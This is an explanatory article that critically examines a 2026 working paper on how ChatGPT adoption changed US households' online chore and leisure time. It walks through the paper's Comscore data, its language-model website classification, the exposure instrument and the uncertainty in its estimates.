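# Generative AI and productivity at home: the 2026 study of ChatGPT in US households and its unequal adoption

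## The study and the terms needed to read it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Most economic research on such tools concerns paid work, but *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studies their effects at home. It uses browsing records from home computers in the United States from 2021 to 2024 to estimate how ChatGPT changed the time households spend on online chores and online entertainment. Michael Blank teaches finance at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Gregor Schubert works at UCLA's Anderson School of Management, and Miao Ben Zhang works at USC's Marshall School of Business.

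The study reports three findings. Households that adopted ChatGPT became 76% to 176% more efficient at online chores, according to the study's preferred range of estimates. The same households spent more time on online leisure, such as social media and streaming, while their time on chores hardly changed. Younger and higher-income households adopted ChatGPT at higher rates than older and lower-income ones, and this gap grew through 2024.

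These findings rest on different kinds of evidence. The browsing records show directly which households visited ChatGPT. The effect on leisure is a statistical estimate from the same records. Blank and colleagues use an economic model to infer the efficiency gain from how households divided their time, rather than measuring it by timing chores before and after. In the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), a conference talk given on May 19, Schubert called these efficiency estimates "very sensitive to various assumptions."

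### Versions and publication status

The paper has gone through at least three versions, and its emphasis has changed. The oldest abstract is probably the one in the American Economic Association's *The Impact of Generative AI and LLMs on Publishers, Advertising, Productivity* (2026), the program of a session on January 5, 2026, where the paper is titled "Generative AI and Household Inequality." That abstract covers who adopts the technology and for what purpose, and contains no efficiency figure.

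The November 2025 conference version of *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) reported that adopting ChatGPT reduces households' productive online activities and increases their leisure. The current version, posted on the preprint server arXiv on March 3, 2026, replaces the first result and finds that time on productive tasks is unchanged. It also measures each household's earlier habits over calendar year 2021 instead of July 2021 to June 2022.

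The study is still a working paper. Sudheer Chava, the Georgia Tech finance professor who moderated the May talk, said one of the two papers Schubert had presented was forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance* and the other would probably reach a top journal. The forthcoming one seems to be Schubert's earlier work on firms. The March 2026 version of the study appears to be the latest public one, since *The GenAI Divide* (Waikar 2026), an article for Stanford's business school dated August 6, still gives the March numbers.

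All three universities have publicized the work. Stanford published *AI’s big productivity boost?* in April 2026, and USC Marshall published *New Research Reveals AI Is Boosting Productivity at Home* on April 29. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* is undated. The articles are readable and mostly accurate, but some of their wording goes further than the data. USC Marshall wrote that ChatGPT users completed tasks 76% to 176% more efficiently than non-users, which sounds as though both groups had been timed. Stanford wrote that users spent their free time "relaxing with friends," which browsing records cannot show. The articles also cite more than 200,000 households, but the main estimates rest on the 42,886 that met the authors' conditions. The UCLA article is the most careful. It notes that the data leave out smartphones and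 that the authors discourage readers from drawing conclusions about unpaid hours as a whole.

### Unpaid work and leisure

A parent might spend 90 minutes online in the evening paying the electricity bill, comparing flights and helping a daughter with fractions. The family might then spend another 90 minutes watching a series and scrolling through Instagram. GDP leaves out the family's time in both cases, but economists regard only the first 90 minutes as production.

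The usual test, proposed by the economist Margaret Reid in 1934, is whether the household could pay someone else to do the activity. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, applies the same test in its supplementary accounts for the home. Child care passes because many parents pay for it, but watching television fails because nobody pays another person to do it for them. In the imaginary evening, the household could hire a bookkeeper to pay the bill, a travel agent to find the flights and a tutor to take over the fractions.

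If the family hired the tutor, the fee would count toward GDP, but a parent's unpaid help doesn't, even if the daughter learns the same fractions. Economists call such unpaid work home production, or household production. In the BEA working paper *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, Bridgman (2026) estimates that it made up 16% of GDP in 2024 when GDP is extended to include it, and 30% of consumer spending extended in the same way. Americans spend more time on leisure than on home production. In 2025, they averaged 5.16 hours a day on leisure and sports, compared with 1.99 hours on household activities and 0.69 hours on purchases, according to survey figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

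The distinction matters because the family wants the result of a chore and would gladly get it in fewer minutes, but watches the series to enjoy the time itself. If ChatGPT cuts the flight search from 40 minutes to 10, the family has its flights and a spare half hour, which an economist can call a productivity gain. Watching half an hour less of the series brings no comparable gain.

In the 1970s, Reuben Gronau argued in *Leisure, Home Production and Work* that economists could safely combine leisure and work at home if both responded alike to changes in people's circumstances, or if the relative price of the two stayed constant and nobody cared how time was split between them. He set out to show that neither assumption holds. The ChatGPT results, if they are right, are another example of the two differing, because chore time stayed flat while leisure time rose. An analyst who added them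 together would see only that people spent more time at the computer.

The study's "productive browsing" category is broader than home production as BEA defines it. The category covers time on websites used mainly for chores, shopping, information, education or job search. Education falls outside BEA's definition because people can't pay someone else to learn for them. Blank, by contrast, told Waikar that home production consists of things that are productive but bring no intrinsic enjoyment, such as paying bills or arranging travel. Because productive browsing includes education, time in the category could stay flat while people studied less and shopped more, or the reverse. Blank offered Stanford a hopeful reading, that people get through tedious tasks faster, and a less hopeful one, that they do not seem to spend the time they save learning new skills.

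In another respect the category is much narrower than home production, since most housework happens away from a screen. Bridgman estimates that cooking alone made up 24% of the value added in household production in 2024. Household management (18%) and shopping (9%) are the services closest to online chores, and only part of each takes place online. Doubling a household's efficiency at online chores would therefore raise its overall efficiency at housework by far less.

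Bridgman also excludes home computers from the equipment he counts toward household production, because they have significant leisure uses. Blank and colleagues cannot exclude them, because their data come only from home computers. They therefore have to divide computer use between chores and leisure, website by website.

### Percentage points and log points

Some of the study's results are changes in shares, which can be stated in percentage points or in percent. If leisure rises from 40% to 50% of a household's time online, its share has risen by 10 percentage points, or by 25 percent, because 10 is a quarter of 40. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert's account for general readers in Augmented Returns, gives the main results in percentage points, with the leisure share of browsing rising by 31 and the productive share falling by 21.

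An activity's share of time can fall even when the minutes spent on it don't. If the imaginary family still spends 90 minutes on chores but increases its entertainment from 90 minutes to 135, chores fall by 10 percentage points, from 50% of the evening to 40%. Schubert could therefore tell the Atlanta Fed audience both that adopters devote "a lot less of their time" to productive browsing and that the absolute time barely changed.

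For changes in the amount of time, the authors work in log points. One log point is a hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm, so the change from one amount to another is

100 × ln(time after ÷ time before).

The table shows what this gives for a household that starts from 60 minutes.

| Minutes before | Minutes after | Change in percent | Change in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | +10 | +9.5 |
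| 60 | 120 | +100 | +69 |
| 60 | 30 | −50 | −69 |
| 60 | 272 | +353 | +151 |

The two measures are nearly equal for small changes but differ more as changes get larger. Economists like logarithms because a doubling and a halving have the same size with opposite signs, and a proportional change counts equally for a household that browses ten minutes a day and one that browses five hours.

The last row matches the study's estimate for leisure browsing, a rise of 151 log points, or a factor of about 4.5. Reading it as 151% understates the rise by more than half. This is a startling effect for a chatbot, and the efficiency range is calculated from it.

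### Correlation and causal effect

The causal effect of ChatGPT is the difference between what a household does after adopting it and what the same household would have done without it. Adoption can be correlated with productive browsing even when this effect is zero. For example, if 20 of 100 adopting households had just lost a job and each spent ten extra hours a month on job sites because of the job loss, adopters would average two hours a month more productive browsing than non-adopters.

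In Augmented Returns, Schubert gives job loss as his example of what could mislead a simple comparison. A newly unemployed person may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and searching for work online at the same time, both because of the job loss.

The study uses an instrument, a variable that shifts adoption but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. The instrument is exposure, the share of a household's 2021 browsing time that went to sites whose activities ChatGPT could largely replace. Households with high exposure had more to gain from a chatbot and adopted it more often. A job lost in 2023 cannot have caused browsing habits in 2021, so the instrument avoids mistaking the effect of such a later event for the effect of ChatGPT.

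Households that spent much of 2021 on homework sites, for example, might still have changed without ChatGPT, perhaps because a pupil was about to finish school. Blank and colleagues compare households of similar age, income and region, and find no diverging trends in the year before ChatGPT appeared. This makes it more believable that the households would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT, but it doesn't prove it, because a household can change later for other reasons.

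### Which ChatGPT the study measured

The browsing records end in December 2024, probably because 2024 was the latest complete year when the study was done. Its main estimates compare 2024 with 2022, and it sorted websites into categories with a language model version dated May 2025. The period contains somewhat less evidence than its length suggests, because ChatGPT existed for only the last 25 months of it and the effects of exposure on adoption became pronounced only toward the end of 2024.

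ChatGPT in those months was mainly a tool for answering questions and writing drafts. Paying subscribers got GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, while free users stayed on an older model until May 2024. In September 2023 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could also handle images and speech. Blank and colleagues' list of what ChatGPT could replace included translation, drafting emails and other documents, general knowledge, simplified explanations of school subjects, basic product comparisons, beginner's programming help and simple data reports. In the imaginary evening, ChatGPT could explain fractions and suggest how to look for a flight, but the parent still had to book the flight and pay the bill.

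Tools in 2026 can do much more. At the Atlanta Fed, Schubert dated the rise of agentic tools to November 2025. These tools plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. A user can now ask in the evening for a report on every company in the S&P 500 and have it by morning, a job that he said would once have taken an analyst several months. Chava showed a chart on which the newest models succeed half the time at tasks that take people 16 hours. Schubert said that any estimate in this field is "almost immediately out of date" and that he expects the potential gains to grow as models improve.

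That seems a fair expectation for a single chore. But it doesn't justify scaling up the 2024 figures, because people who first tried ChatGPT in 2026 may be very different from the early adopters. The method would also need rethinking for newer tools, because minutes on a travel site are a reasonable measure of a parent's effort only if the parent is doing the browsing.

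## How browsing records became measures of chores, leisure and exposure

The raw data come from Comscore, an American company that measures website audiences for publishers and advertisers. Comscore recruits households that agree to run tracking software on their computers. The software records which websites people visit and for how long, but not whether they are doing a chore or having fun. Blank and colleagues had to make that distinction themselves and estimate how useful ChatGPT would be to each household.

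### The panel and its records

Mitchell, Jurkowitz and Olmstead (2014) describe two ways that people joined Comscore's US panel, which they drew on for their Pew Research Center report, *Social, Search and Direct*. Some volunteered after seeing a banner ad, and others accepted free software in return for being tracked. Neither route produces a random sample of Americans, and people who agree to be tracked in return for free software may differ from other Americans of the same age and income.

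Each visit record contains the time, the length in seconds, the web address, Comscore's code for the type of site and a number linking the visit to others in the same session. Comscore also supplies the household's location, its size, its income in eight brackets and the age of its head in eleven. The company drops visits shorter than three seconds, ends a session after 30 minutes without activity and removes bot traffic. The paper doesn't explain how the 30-minute rule treats a two-hour film played without a click, which could affect the leisure figures.

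Most academics work with only part of these data. According to WRDS's *comScore*, a catalog page of the Wharton School's data service for researchers, the academic release is a subset of the panel. Blank and colleagues say it covers about 50,000 households a year and records only the main site of each session. Their own data cover every household in the panel and every address within a session, so they can examine what people did just before and after opening ChatGPT.

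Even so, the researchers probably could not see what people searched for. Comscore's *Perform custom behavioural analyses* describes a standard feed in which web addresses come without the query string, the part that can contain the words someone typed into a search box. Comscore supplies search phrases in a separate file, and the paper does not mention using one.

Each "household" in the study's data is one computer, identified by a machine number. Mitchell and colleagues reported that 60.7% of the devices in Comscore's panel had a single user. If that is still roughly true, most of the study's households are one person's computer, labeled with the age of the household head. A teenager's laptop could appear as a household headed by a 50-year-old.

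The largest gap in the browsing records is phone use. Comscore tracks phones, but in 2014 it did so with a separate group of people, and it still lists separate desktop and mobile panels. Adding phone records for the same households would therefore have been difficult. Without them, someone who switches from using Instagram on a phone to using it on a laptop seems to have gained leisure. The records also leave out offline activity, so if a family spends a saved half hour on a walk, they show only that the family spent less time online.

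Web tracking often misses some of the devices and browsers a person uses. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is, using data from Spain, Portugal and Italy. According to a University of Oxford summary, more than 70% of participants in commercial panels had at least one untracked device or browser, and the resulting estimates were often substantially biased. The number and type of devices people owned mattered more than their personal characteristics. The percentage may differ in the United States, but tracking a single computer is unlikely to capture all of a family's online activity there either.

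### From 303,244 computers to 42,886

The study starts with 303,244 computers and uses about one in seven of them for its main estimates.

| Sample | Computers left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All computers in the data | 303,244 | – |
| After removing work computers | 291,649 | 11,595 |
| After removing those without demographic data | 243,650 | 47,999 |
| After removing those with under an hour of browsing from July 2021 to June 2022 | 199,783 | 43,867 |
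| Main regressions | 42,886 | 156,897 |

The paper doesn't itemize the last and largest drop. The main regressions compare browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022 and also require a record of habits in 2021, so a computer has to appear in all three years, and few do. The appendix's counts of quarterly records and computers imply an average of just under nine quarters per computer, out of a possible sixteen. Turnover on that scale probably accounts for most of the loss.

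The remaining computers belong to people who kept the same machine, with the tracking software installed, for about three years. People who often replace their laptops, or who gave up their computer for a phone, are more likely to have dropped out. Blank and colleagues do not compare the households that stayed with those that left.

The stated rules also differ between the main text, which requires browsing in at least six months of 2021 and at least one month after ChatGPT's release, and the appendix table, which requires one hour of browsing between July 2021 and June 2022. Blank and colleagues used those dates as their benchmark period in the November 2025 version, so the table is probably left over from that version. The number of computers that meet the current rules may differ somewhat from 199,783. The figure of 42,886 is safer because it appears in all the main results.

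The study compares its sample with internet-using households in the 2022 American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The table below merges some of the study's brackets.

| | Comscore sample | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $40,000 | 42.6% | 24.4% |
| $40,000 to $60,000 | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| $60,000 to $200,000 | 24.5% | 50.0% |
| Over $200,000 | 18.9% | 11.3% |
| Household head aged 18 to 24 | 7.2% | 4.1% |
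| 25 to 44 | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| 45 to 54 | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| 55 to 64 | 16.7% | 18.6% |
| 65 and over | 13.5% | 24.9% |

Comscore's sample differs greatly from the census sample. Households with incomes between $60,000 and $200,000 make up half of the census sample but only a quarter of Comscore's. The paper describes the 45-to-54 group as "somewhat" over-represented, but its share is more than double the census figure. The share of households headed by someone 65 or over is only about half the census figure, which the paper's discussion of the table doesn't mention.

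To correct for this, the researchers weight each household so that the sample's combined mix of income and age matches the census survey. If the weights used income alone, a household earning between $150,000 and $200,000 would count as about 3.7 households, and one earning between $25,000 and $40,000 as about half a household. The actual weights use income and age together, as of November 2022. For most of the analysis, each household also stays in its November 2022 income and age group, in case adopting ChatGPT later affected its income.

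Weighting corrects the mix of households in the sample, but when a group has few sampled households, it relies on those few being typical of the group. It can't correct for whatever makes people willing to install tracking software.

### Sorting 160,000 websites into chores and leisure

The records contain millions of websites. Blank and colleagues classified about 160,000 domains (the main part of a web address, such as google.com). These domains account for more than 95% of internet use. The November version covered 100,000.

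A program first visits each domain and copies the owner's title, description and keywords from the page's source code. The authors then send this text to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and ask it to describe the site in two or three sentences and list the five main activities that people do there. The prompt excludes side activities such as setting up an account. If a site has no usable description, the model uses its training data or infers the answer from similar sites. If the model refuses to answer because of sexual content, the authors classify the site as adult content, which counts as leisure.

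In a further prompt, the researchers have the model give each site two labels. The first is the site's main use, which can be productive, leisure, or advertising and content delivery (services that send ads, images or video to other sites). The second is whether the site has a single use or important uses for both productive activity and leisure. Together, the labels give four categories: productive, leisure, mixed and advertising. The researchers keep advertising separate because these services generate huge numbers of page views that nobody chose to make.

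The prompt also counts paid work as productive, although paid work is not home production. The study removed only computers marked as work-owned, so an accountant who does her job on her own laptop adds to her household's productive browsing. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the productive category is paid work.

In one of two checks on the labels, two of the authors labeled the 70 most-viewed domains by hand and adjusted the prompt until the model's answers "substantially agreed" with their own. That is a sensible way to write a prompt, but it isn't a real test, because they fitted the wording to those same 70 sites. A test would need a fresh set of hand-labeled sites, and the paper reports none.

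The other check used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did over a day. The authors turned each website and survey activity into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They matched website activities to the nearest survey activities, had a language model choose the main one for each site, and then used an existing classification of survey activities to label sites as productive or leisure. The resulting labels were "very similar" to the originals, but many sites got no label because nothing in the survey fitted them. The authors report no rate of agreement for either check. Both methods start from the same machine-written lists of activities, so a mistake in those lists would affect both.

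Errors among obscure sites probably matter little, since the nine sites in this table accounted for 48% of all browsing time in 2021. The last column shows how many of each site's five activities ChatGPT could replace, according to the language model.

| Site | Label | Share of browsing time, 2021 | Replaceable activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Productive | 13.7% | 3 of 5 |
| YouTube | Mixed | 13.6% | 1 of 5 |
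| MSN | Mixed | 9.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Yahoo | Mixed | 3.8% | 2 of 5 |
| Amazon | Productive | 2.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Bing | Productive | 1.9% | 2 of 5 |
| Facebook | Leisure | 1.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Instructure (school software) | Productive | 1.1% | 3 of 5 |
| Microsoft's live.com | Productive | 1.1% | 3 of 5 |

Google's label matters most because Google makes up a quarter of all productive browsing. As UCLA Anderson Review points out, a Google search counts as productive even if the person is looking for cat videos. Time on ChatGPT's site also counts as productive, so the category stays the same when someone asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google.

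YouTube is harder to classify because people use it both to learn how to fix taps and to watch music videos. Labelling it as mixed avoids a wrong guess but leaves the largest video site out of the leisure figures. If someone switches from watching comedy on YouTube to watching it on Twitch, a streaming site labelled as leisure, their measured leisure browsing rises even though their habits have barely changed.

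The paper's figures imply that productive sites took up about 55% of browsing time in 2021, mixed sites 27%, and leisure sites other than adult ones 12%. For someone who spends an hour online, 12% is about seven minutes, so a large percentage increase in leisure browsing can add only a few minutes.

### The exposure formula

The exposure measure uses the same lists of five activities per site. A language model labels each activity "yes" if ChatGPT could partially or completely replace it and "no" otherwise.

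To guide the answers, the authors listed 15 kinds of tasks that ChatGPT could take over. They based the list on an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and added ChatGPT's image and speech abilities.

A "yes" can mean that ChatGPT replaces only part of a service. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, scores 4 out of 5, although in 2024 ChatGPT could explain a tax rule but not file a return.

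The household's exposure is then

Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ × 1[Eⱼ ∈ {4, 5}]

Here φᵢⱼ is the share of household i's 2021 browsing time spent on site j, and Eⱼ is the number of that site's five activities that ChatGPT could replace. The term in brackets equals 1 if Eⱼ is 4 or 5, and 0 otherwise. Exposure is therefore the share of a household's browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could replace at least four of the five activities.

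Suppose a mother is looking for a job and her son is in ninth grade. In 2021 they spent 500 hours on their computer, all on four sites. The hours are invented, but the scores come from the study.

| Site | Hours | Share of time | Score | Counts as | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 200 | 40% | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| YouTube | 175 | 35% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Quizlet (flash cards) | 75 | 15% | 5 | 1 | 15% |
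| Indeed (job ads) | 50 | 10% | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| Total | 500 | 100% | | | 25% |

The family's exposure is 25%, compared with a sample average of 10.7%. Its 200 hours on Google don't raise that figure, even though looking things up is one of the most obvious uses of a chatbot.

Blank and colleagues justify the cut-off by arguing that switching takes effort, so people won't leave a familiar site unless ChatGPT can do most of what they use it for. That seems reasonable, but the exposure measure depends heavily on the cut-off. If the language model had classified one more of Google's activities as replaceable, this family's exposure would rise from 25% to 65%. Across the whole sample, the same change would roughly double average exposure, because Google accounts for 13.7% of browsing time. The paper doesn't report its main results with a different cut-off.

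A measure without a cut-off would credit every site in proportion to its score, which would put this family at 54%. The authors report that, counted this way, 39% of browsing activity across all households is replaceable. They also assume that people divide their time on a site evenly among its five activities, because the records don't show what anyone did there.

Education and reference sites dominate the high-scoring group. Among sites with a score of 5, Wikipedia takes the most time, and the next four include Quizlet, the textbook publisher W. W. Norton and MathXL, a site for math homework. Among sites scoring 4, Edgenuity, which provides online courses for schools, ranks third, behind Intuit and Microsoft's office.com and just ahead of Indeed. A household with a pupil or student is therefore likely to have high exposure. Many American schools were still teaching partly online in early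 2021, so some households may have scored high because of temporary online schooling rather than lasting habits. The main regressions adjust for how each household divided its time among broad types of site, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

The regressions use the natural logarithm of exposure. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is about 1.3 on this scale, which multiplies exposure by 3.7, for example from 5% to 18%. Zero has no logarithm, so dropping households with zero exposure may explain why the main regressions have 988 fewer households than a simpler comparison in the appendix that leaves exposure out.

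### What counts as adoption

A household counts as an adopter from the first time its tracked computer opens the ChatGPT site, even if it never visits the site again. The definition is deliberately loose because a household that stops visiting may have moved to the phone app or to another chatbot. By this measure, 9.3% of households had adopted ChatGPT by the last quarter of 2023 and 16.3% by the last quarter of 2024.

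Many of these adopters seem to have been light users. In the November version, Blank and colleagues found that 14.0% of households had visited ChatGPT by December 2024, but fewer than half of those, 6.3% of all households, were regular users. The March version leaves out regular use but reports that ChatGPT took up 0.40% of all browsing time in the last quarter of 2024, or about 14 seconds per hour of browsing, averaged over users and non-users.

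The measure also misses some users of generative AI. A household counts as a non-adopter if its members use ChatGPT only on their phones, an office computer or a second laptop, or if they use only Claude or Google's chatbot. As expected, surveys show higher rates of use. The paper cites a Pew survey from February 2024 in which 23% of adults had used ChatGPT, and another from later that year in which about a third of respondents had used some form of generative AI outside work. The surveys count people rather than computers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the paper acknowledges that its own figure is a lower bound.

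Comscore's *How AI Is Reshaping the Consumer Journey and Business Decisions* (2026) gives some idea of the importance of phones. In January 2025, just after the study's data end, AI assistants had a reach of 25% on desktop computers and 12% on mobile devices. By March 2026 the figures were 36% and 23%. It is reassuring that computers were the more common route at the time of the study, though these figures cover many tools besides ChatGPT and aren't limited to home computers. Since mobile reach has nearly doubled, the same method would probably miss more users today.

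Missed adopters could also inflate the study's results. The study essentially estimates the effect of adopting ChatGPT by dividing the extra leisure browsing of high-exposure households by their extra adoption. If the records caught only half of that extra adoption, the estimated effect per adopter would be twice the true one.

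## What ChatGPT did to time spent online

In an appendix, Blank and colleagues compare households that adopted ChatGPT with households that didn't, which is the most direct way to look for an effect of ChatGPT. The result is close to the opposite of their main finding.

### Adopters against non-adopters

The researchers calculate how much each household's browsing time changed between 2022 and 2024. They then compare adopters with non-adopters in the same income bracket, age bracket and metropolitan area.

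| Type of browsing | Adopters' extra growth, in logs | In percent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.508 | +66 |
| Productive | 0.539 | +71 |
| Mixed | 0.407 | +50 |
| Leisure | 0.392 | +48 |

Productive browsing grew more than leisure browsing, and its share of adopters' time rose by about one percentage point. Taken at face value, the numbers would mean ChatGPT led people to spend 71% more time on online chores.

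Blank and colleagues don't take them at face value, and they seem right not to. People often start using a chatbot because something else in their lives has changed, such as the job loss in Schubert's example. In the November 2025 version, they add that some people may first come across ChatGPT at work, and that people with such jobs may differ from others of the same age and income. That version's graphs show that adopters' browsing was already following a different trend before ChatGPT came out. After its release, they spent a growing share of their time on sites that ChatGPT could replace. This makes more sense if a growing need for those sites drew people to ChatGPT than if ChatGPT caused the increase.

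The way the study records adoption probably adds to the problem. A family might hardly touch its desktop computer in 2022 but use it every evening in 2024, after a laptop breaks. All kinds of browsing on the desktop would then rise, and so would the chance of a recorded visit to ChatGPT. This could help explain why adopters' browsing grew by about half or more in every category.

### From exposure to an effect per adopter

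To get around these problems, Blank and colleagues compare households by their exposure in 2021 instead of by whether they adopted ChatGPT. They estimate how much more often highly exposed households adopted it, and how much more those households' browsing grew between 2022 and 2024. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an effect per adopting household.

They chose these two years because ChatGPT use grew substantially only in 2024, and because annual comparisons smooth out short-term changes. Measuring each household against its own browsing in 2022 also removes permanent differences between households, such as one family always watching more films than another.

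A one-unit rise in log exposure multiplies exposure by about 2.7, for example from 5% of browsing time to 13.6%. The study finds that such a rise increases the probability of adoption by 1.9 percentage points and leisure time by about 3% (0.029 log points).

Imagine 1,000 households with an exposure of 5% and another 1,000 that are similar except that their exposure is 13.6%. By the end of 2024, the second group contains 19 more adopters. Its leisure browsing has also grown by 0.029 log units more per household, which adds up to 29 units across the group. If exposure matters only because it leads to adoption, the 19 extra adopters must account for all 29 units, or about 1.5 each:

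0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

The study's own figure, calculated before rounding, is 1.512, which means that adopting ChatGPT multiplies a household's leisure browsing by an estimated 4.5 (e^1.512 is about 4.5). The same division gives a large increase for all browsing (0.024 ÷ 0.019) and none for productive browsing, where the growth associated with exposure rounds to 0.000.

In the records, households with 2.7 times the exposure did only about 3% more leisure browsing. The factor of 4.5 comes from attributing this whole difference to the roughly 2% of households whose adoption depended on the extra exposure.

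Dividing by 0.019 is the same as multiplying by about 53, so it also magnifies any error. If something unrelated to ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by 1% in the more exposed group, the estimated effect per adopter would be 1.7 times too large. An unrelated difference of 3% would be enough to produce the entire result.

This method would also be unreliable if the instrument barely predicted adoption, because it would involve dividing by a number that might really be zero. That isn't a concern for the sample as a whole, where the F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 104. Economists traditionally start to worry when it is below about 10.

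### The main estimates and their uncertainty

The authors report each estimate with its t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. They don't print confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals in the last column are derived from the t-statistics.

| Outcome | Estimate | Equivalent to | Implied 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All browsing time | +1.243 | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 9.5 times |
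| Leisure time | +1.512 | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 18.5 times |
| Productive time | +0.011 | 1.01 times as much | 0.4 to 2.8 times |
| Mixed time | −0.285 | 0.75 times as much | 0.2 to 2.6 times |
| Leisure share | +0.307 | +30.7 points | +16 to +45 points |
| Productive share | −0.215 | −21.5 points | −37 to −6 points |
| Mixed share | −0.092 | −9.2 points | −20 to +2 points |

The leisure estimate is only just statistically different from zero. The data are compatible with anything from an increase of about a tenth, which would be unsurprising, to an eighteenfold increase, which would be very hard to believe. The figure of 4.5 therefore deserves little weight.

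The finding that productive time is "unchanged" needs even more caution. The estimate is almost exactly zero, but the interval runs from a fall of nearly two-thirds to almost a tripling. ChatGPT could have halved or doubled the time these households spent on chores, and the study might still have found no significant change. "No detectable change" would be a better description. This uncertainty matters later because the authors use the near-zero figure as an exact input when they calculate the efficiency gain.

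The estimated changes in shares are much more precise than the estimated changes in time. When a household uses its computer more overall, its time on every type of site rises, which adds noise to the time estimates but does not change the shares. The best-supported result in the table is therefore that the mix of browsing shifted toward leisure, while the amount of leisure time people gained is far less certain.

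We can check whether the estimates fit together by applying them to 100 minutes of browsing, split among types of site as in 2021. The next table does this, counting time on any site not classed as productive or mixed as leisure.

| | Minutes before | Minutes after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 55 | 56 | 55% | 35% |
| Mixed | 27 | 20 | 27% | 13% |
| Leisure | 18 | 82 | 18% | 52% |
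| Total | 100 | 158 | 100% | 100% |

The shares come out close to the study's direct estimates, with leisure up 34 percentage points and productive browsing down 20. But the total rises to 158 minutes, while the direct estimate for all browsing would put it at about 347, so it would be unwise to rely on the total. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because 158 minutes is within the interval for total browsing, and averages of logarithms don't have to add up the way minutes do. In those averages, a household that goes from one minute of leisure to ten counts as much as one that goes from half an hour to five hours.

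How the authors treated households with no leisure browsing could also matter. Zero has no logarithm, yet every column of the main table has the same 42,886 households. Either all of them visited at least one leisure site in both years, or the authors replaced zeros with a small number. The table notes don't include this detail. If the authors replaced zeros, a household's first half hour of Netflix could register as an enormous increase.

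In the 100-minute example, the extra leisure also doesn't come out of recorded chore time. Leisure rises by 64 minutes, but productive browsing stays about the same and mixed browsing falls by only seven minutes. Unless people leave a video running while they do something else, the remaining time must come from outside the browser, perhaps from phones, television, sleep or housework. At the Atlanta Fed, Schubert interpreted the rise in leisure as a sign that households "somehow" have more time to spend online, but the records can't show where that time came from.

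### Why the two comparisons disagree

In the simple comparison, adopters' productive browsing grew by 0.539 and their leisure browsing by 0.392. With exposure as the instrument, the estimates are 0.011 for productive browsing and 1.512 for leisure browsing. The authors attribute the difference to the simple comparison mixing the effect of ChatGPT with the circumstances that led people to adopt it. This is quite plausible for productive browsing. It would mean that adopters would have increased their time on productive sites by about 70% relative to similar non-adopters even without ChatGPT, and people who are looking for work or starting a course might well do that.

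Leisure browsing is harder to explain this way. If both estimates were exact and ChatGPT affected all adopters alike, adopters' leisure browsing would have fallen by about two-thirds relative to similar non-adopters without ChatGPT. Losing a job doesn't usually have that effect, since unemployed people tend to have more free time. A demanding new course might, but such cases would have to be very common among adopters to explain a fall that large.

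Much of the disagreement about amounts of time could be due to chance, since both figures from the simple comparison lie within the wide intervals of the main estimates. Chance can't explain the disagreement about shares, because the interval for the change in leisure share starts at +16 points, whereas adopters' leisure share fell slightly in the simple comparison.

Two main possibilities remain besides the study's explanation. The households whose adoption depended on exposure may have responded very differently from other adopters, or exposure may be linked to leisure browsing for reasons unrelated to adoption. The simple comparison also leaves out two controls for browsing habits that the main regressions include. Repeating it with those controls would have shown how much of the reversal comes from the instrument itself.

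### School and other threats to the instrument

In Augmented Returns, Schubert writes that exposure "is unlikely to correlate with other life changes," but finishing school is an exception. If a family's 16-year-old daughter used Quizlet and MathXL every weeknight in 2021 and had left school by 2024, the homework sites would disappear from the family computer, and games and streaming might take their place, whether or not anyone opened ChatGPT. The household would appear in the data as highly exposed and as having shifted toward leisure.

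The online schooling of early 2021 is probably a smaller problem. Most American schools were teaching in classrooms again by 2022, so much of the fall in online schoolwork happened before the comparison begins. By contrast, pupils finish school every year, including 2023 and 2024.

The authors have several defenses, one of which is to control for the types of site that each household used. They calculate each household's expected exposure from how it divided its time among Comscore's content categories, such as education or shopping. The comparison then relies on differences within those categories. For example, a household that used Quizlet, where ChatGPT can replace all five activities, counts as more exposed than one that spent as much time on Instructure's school software, where ChatGPT can replace three.

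This should help a good deal, but the control appears to be a single number. A household with a schoolchild and one with a keen reader of reference sites could have the same expected exposure but would probably change differently over the next three years. Controlling separately for time on education sites would address the problem more directly.

The authors also compare only households in the same income bracket, age bracket and metropolitan area. Eight income brackets, six age brackets and 210 areas make 10,080 possible groups for 42,886 households, or about four households per group, so the match on these three characteristics is close. However, the age is that of the household head, which is a weak indicator of whether a teenager lives there. In November, Blank and colleagues also matched households on size and on whether they included children. The March regressions omit these two characteristics,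 although they are the most relevant to schooling.

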